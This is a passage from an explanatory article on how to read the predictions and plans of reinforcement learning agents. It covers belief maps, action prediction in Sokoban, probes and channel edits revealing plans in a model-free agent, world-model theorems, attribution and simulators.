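Yau and colleagues' solution is to record the missing information while the agent learns. After each step, ordinary Q-learning adjusts a value as follows:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\,]$$

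Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $a^*$ is the action with the highest value there, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. A second table, the belief map $\mathbf H(s,a)$, estimates how often the agent will visit each combination of state and action afterwards, with later visits discounted. Its update has the same form:

$$\mathbf H(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf H(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,\mathbf 1_{s,a} + \gamma\, \mathbf H(s',a^*) - \mathbf H(s,a)\,]$$

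where $\mathbf 1_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else.

Suppose the agent holds the key two steps from the door and earns a reward of 1 for the second step. The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5, and there is no discounting. After two deliveries, the first step has a value of 0.25, and its belief map contains 0.75 for the first step and 0.25 for the second. Weighting the rewards by these entries gives $0.75 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.25$, which matches the first step's value.

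Yau and colleagues prove that this match holds throughout training if both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. Each update preserves the match because it mixes old and new entries in the same proportions in both tables. The proof doesn't extend to deep Q-learning, where neural networks start with random weights, but the team still found the resulting maps informative.

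A belief map shows which future visits training has counted towards the value so far, so it is not a forecast of what the agent will do. In the example, the agent took the second step both times, but the map gives that step only 0.25 because learning is incomplete.

This difference was useful in blackjack. Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded experience. In one hand, the player had 7 and the dealer showed a 5. The second agent's belief map gave more weight than the first's to going bust after drawing a card, and the team attributes the second agent's habit of stopping too early to this belief. No single card can take a total of 7 past 21, so the map must include busts on later draws. Watching the agent play would reveal the habit but not the exaggerated expectation of going bust.

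In a taxi game, they compared the belief maps for the best and second-best actions and found two different routes that were equally good. This showed that the ambiguity in their proof can occur in an agent that has learned an actual task.

Belief maps become impractical in larger environments. For a simple pole-balancing task, Yau and colleagues divided the possible situations into 162 states with two actions each, so a full set of maps has $324^2$, or about 105,000, entries. A table covering every possible camera image would be impossible. Yau and colleagues suggest mapping visits to human concepts instead, such as a pinned piece in chess.

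"Intended" is also too strong a word for what the maps contain. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) separates intended outcomes from expected side effects. In its basic definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if he could get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

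A belief map would include both outcomes, and so would a decoded rollout. If the rollout shows our agent knocking over a vase on its way to the key, an observer can't tell from it whether breaking the vase was part of the aim, even though the agent has a world model.

### Predicting the next five moves

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares model-based and model-free agents in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

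The experiment compared four agents. MuZero and Thinker plan with a world model. DRC and IMPALA are model-free, but DRC plays as if it plans, for example by solving more levels when it has extra time to compute. A separate neural network predicted each agent's next five actions from the current board and action, either alone or with information from inside the agent. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

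Access to the principal line of MuZero's search tree raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. Thinker's plans helped about as much, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA improved it only moderately.

Chung and colleagues also painted a random floor tile blue and predicted whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The plans improved these predictions, but the model-free agents' activations did not. The tile didn't affect reward, so the model-free agents may have ignored it, whereas the team had trained the world models to reproduce the whole board.

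This is the clearest evidence for a model-based advantage, but it has two limits. First, the team gave MuZero a world model that predicts visible boards, and an ordinary MuZero's latent states might omit the blue tile as well. Second, the test measured what a neural network could extract with up to 50,000 training examples, so DRC's activations might contain a plan in a form that this network didn't learn to use.

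### A plan inside a model-free agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found such a plan in a DRC agent. The agent's memory has the same 8 by 8 layout as the Sokoban board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. Before each move, the agent updates this memory three times, in steps called ticks.

Bush and colleagues guessed two concepts that a planning agent would need for every square:

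- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Each concept has five values: up, down, left, right and never. The team trained linear probes to predict these from the 32 numbers for a single square. They took the correct answers from what the agent later did, so nobody had to label the boards by hand. The probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself, which suggests the agent had already computed most of this information.

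When the team drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. Sometimes a longer route replaced a direct one that turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time. They base the comparison on examples, but they also measured how well the arrows matched the agent's later behaviour, and the match was better when the agent had 15 extra ticks before moving.

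To test whether the plan affected behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally chose the short route. They edited its memory by adding the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random vectors of similar size.

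| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Some random vectors also diverted the agent, and their success varied widely, so disrupting the memory can be enough to divert it. Disruption alone is a harder explanation to support for the box results in the third layer, where random edits almost never produced the long route but the probe's vectors did so four times out of five.

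### Harder levels and the network's weights

Those levels were simple and handmade, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar DRC agent on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the planned direction of a box worked in 49.3% of cases, or in 82.5% when they counted a success in any alternative direction that didn't get the box stuck. Editing the agent's own planned direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser count. On these levels, the part of the plan that controls behaviour seems to be mainly about boxes.

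The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, apparently to gain time to compute its plan. When the team made it wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

Whether the agent searches is less certain. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They couldn't find a value for each plan inside the network and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in this sense.

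Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later showed, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that the same agent's plan can be read without probes. The network has 96 channels, each with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 and identified 59 that store the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing 37 of the plan channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3%.

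The team could then trace how the network builds a plan. Some of its weights copy activity from one square to the next in a channel's direction, just as a push moves a box by one square. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along a route and erases it. Where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a transition model, a model of how actions change the environment. The agent learned it without any component designed for prediction. "Model-free" therefore describes how people built and trained this agent, which may still compute predictions. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained the same way, but couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

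### Must a capable agent contain a model?

Sokoban could be a special case, but there is a theoretical argument that broadly capable agents must also learn how their environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that accept many different goals, including sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals. For each goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. They prove that an observer can then reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

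$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a given next state and $\hat P$ is the reconstructed one. If $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the maximum error is 0.24 for sequences of 11 sub-goals and 0.07 for sequences of 101.

The observer repeatedly offers the agent two incompatible goals, either of which would count as success, and notes which one it pursues. Since the agent is competent, its choice is evidence of which goal is more achievable. Enough of these comparisons determine the probabilities.

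The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment and doesn't choose its actions at random. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. However, the argument doesn't apply to an agent that can only deliver one key, because an observer can't give it other goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from an optimal agent whose goals all concern only the next step.

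Even for a general agent, the reconstruction describes the environment, not the agent's plan. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show how the agent uses the model, or whether it plans with it. An observer might learn that a lock jams 10% of the time without learning whether the agent is heading for that door.

### What each reading requires

A decoder can display a whole scene as soon as training ends, and a search tree is available after every move. The observer doesn't have to guess in advance what the agent represents, because the decoded scene can show a key, a vase or an object nobody thought to look for, as long as the decoder doesn't omit it.

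The Sokoban probes relied on a correct guess that the agent planned in terms of steps and pushes. If it had planned in other terms, they might have found little. They also benefited from a network whose memory has a place for every square of a small board, while a robot's network may not have one for every patch of floor. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

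The Sokoban researchers tested whether the agent's plan affects its behavior, and when they changed the plan, the agent acted differently. Video decoded from Dreamer's imagination plays no part in choosing actions. Edits to DreamerV3's latent state in Crafter, similar to those in Sokoban, had no clear effect. So far, the best causal evidence for a readable plan inside a learned representation comes from the model-free Sokoban agent.

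### What attribution can explain

Attribution is a more general way to inspect a model-free policy, because an observer doesn't need to define concepts such as "box push direction" first. It estimates how much each part of the current image raised or lowered one of the network's outputs, and usually displays the result as coloured regions over the image.

In 2020, researchers applied attribution to a model-free agent that played CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent avoids enemies and circular saws to reach a coin. The regions that attribution highlighted corresponded to objects such as coins, enemies and saws. The agent's value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network had mistaken a shape in the background for a coin. The researchers also edited the network's weights to make it partly blind to saws. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels because of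 saws, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed.

Attribution can reveal what the agent reacts to, and edits can confirm it, but attribution explains the present output in terms of the present image. In our room, it might highlight the key and the door, suggesting that both matter. The highlights wouldn't show whether the agent predicts it will reach the key in three steps or thirty, or which way around the table it will go. Bush and colleagues avoided attribution partly because its results can depend on subjective interpretation.

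Attribution also works on Dreamer's networks, so it isn't an advantage of model-free agents either. The R2-Dreamer paper uses the same idea in its test with partly covered images.

### Running the policy in a separate simulator

An observer can also run a model-free policy in a simulator and watch what it does. Chung and colleagues tried this with DRC and IMPALA by training a world model alongside the agents, which never used it. They ran each policy in the world model for five steps and gave the result to the network that predicted the agent's actions.

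This worked better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the simulator was almost perfect. The team then made accurate simulation harder in three ways: using a smaller world model, randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves, and displaying the agent up to one square from its true position. Action predictions generally lost more accuracy when they came from simulating a policy than when they came from reading explicit plans. A policy in a faulty simulator may encounter boards it has never seen and behave strangely, whereas a planning agent may still follow a plan based on wrong predictions. The results for the blue tile were mixed, and the team trained only one agent of each type for these harder tests.

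A simulator shows what would happen if its own model of the environment were correct. Suppose the lock on our door has broken since training. A simulator that includes the broken lock will show the agent arriving with the key and failing, while one with a working lock will show a delivery. The agent's initial expectation is the same in both simulations. To learn that it expected success, the observer has to examine the agent itself, for instance its value estimate, which remains close to 1.

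A Dreamer film also shows a policy running in a simulator, but the simulator is the world model in which the policy learned to act. If that model contains a working lock, the film shows the delivery that the agent's own model predicts, so it's a poor guide to what will happen at the broken door. An observer worried about the outcome should prefer the most accurate simulator available, whichever kind of agent is being tested.

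### Which questions become easier

| Question | Model-based agent | Model-free agent |
|---|---|---|
| What future does it predict? | Easier: decode a rollout or inspect a tree, then check for errors | Requires belief maps from training, or probes for concepts chosen in advance |
| What will it do next? | Easier when it plans before acting, as MuZero does | Easy with an accurate simulator, harder without one |
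| Which alternatives did it consider? | Easier with a search tree; Dreamer's policy compares no rollouts when it acts | Partly visible in the Sokoban agent |
| What in the current image affects its choice? | Attribution, or covering parts of the image | The same methods |
| Why does it assign this value or probability? | Hard | Equally hard |

A model-based agent is therefore easier to read when the question is about predicted futures, and its advantage is largest when it searches through states that people can recognise. But explaining why Dreamer's policy steps left is much the same problem as explaining a model-free policy. Although MuZero's tree links a move to the values at the ends of its branches, a few moves ahead, explaining those values still requires probes and edits like those that Bush and colleagues used on an agent with no tree.
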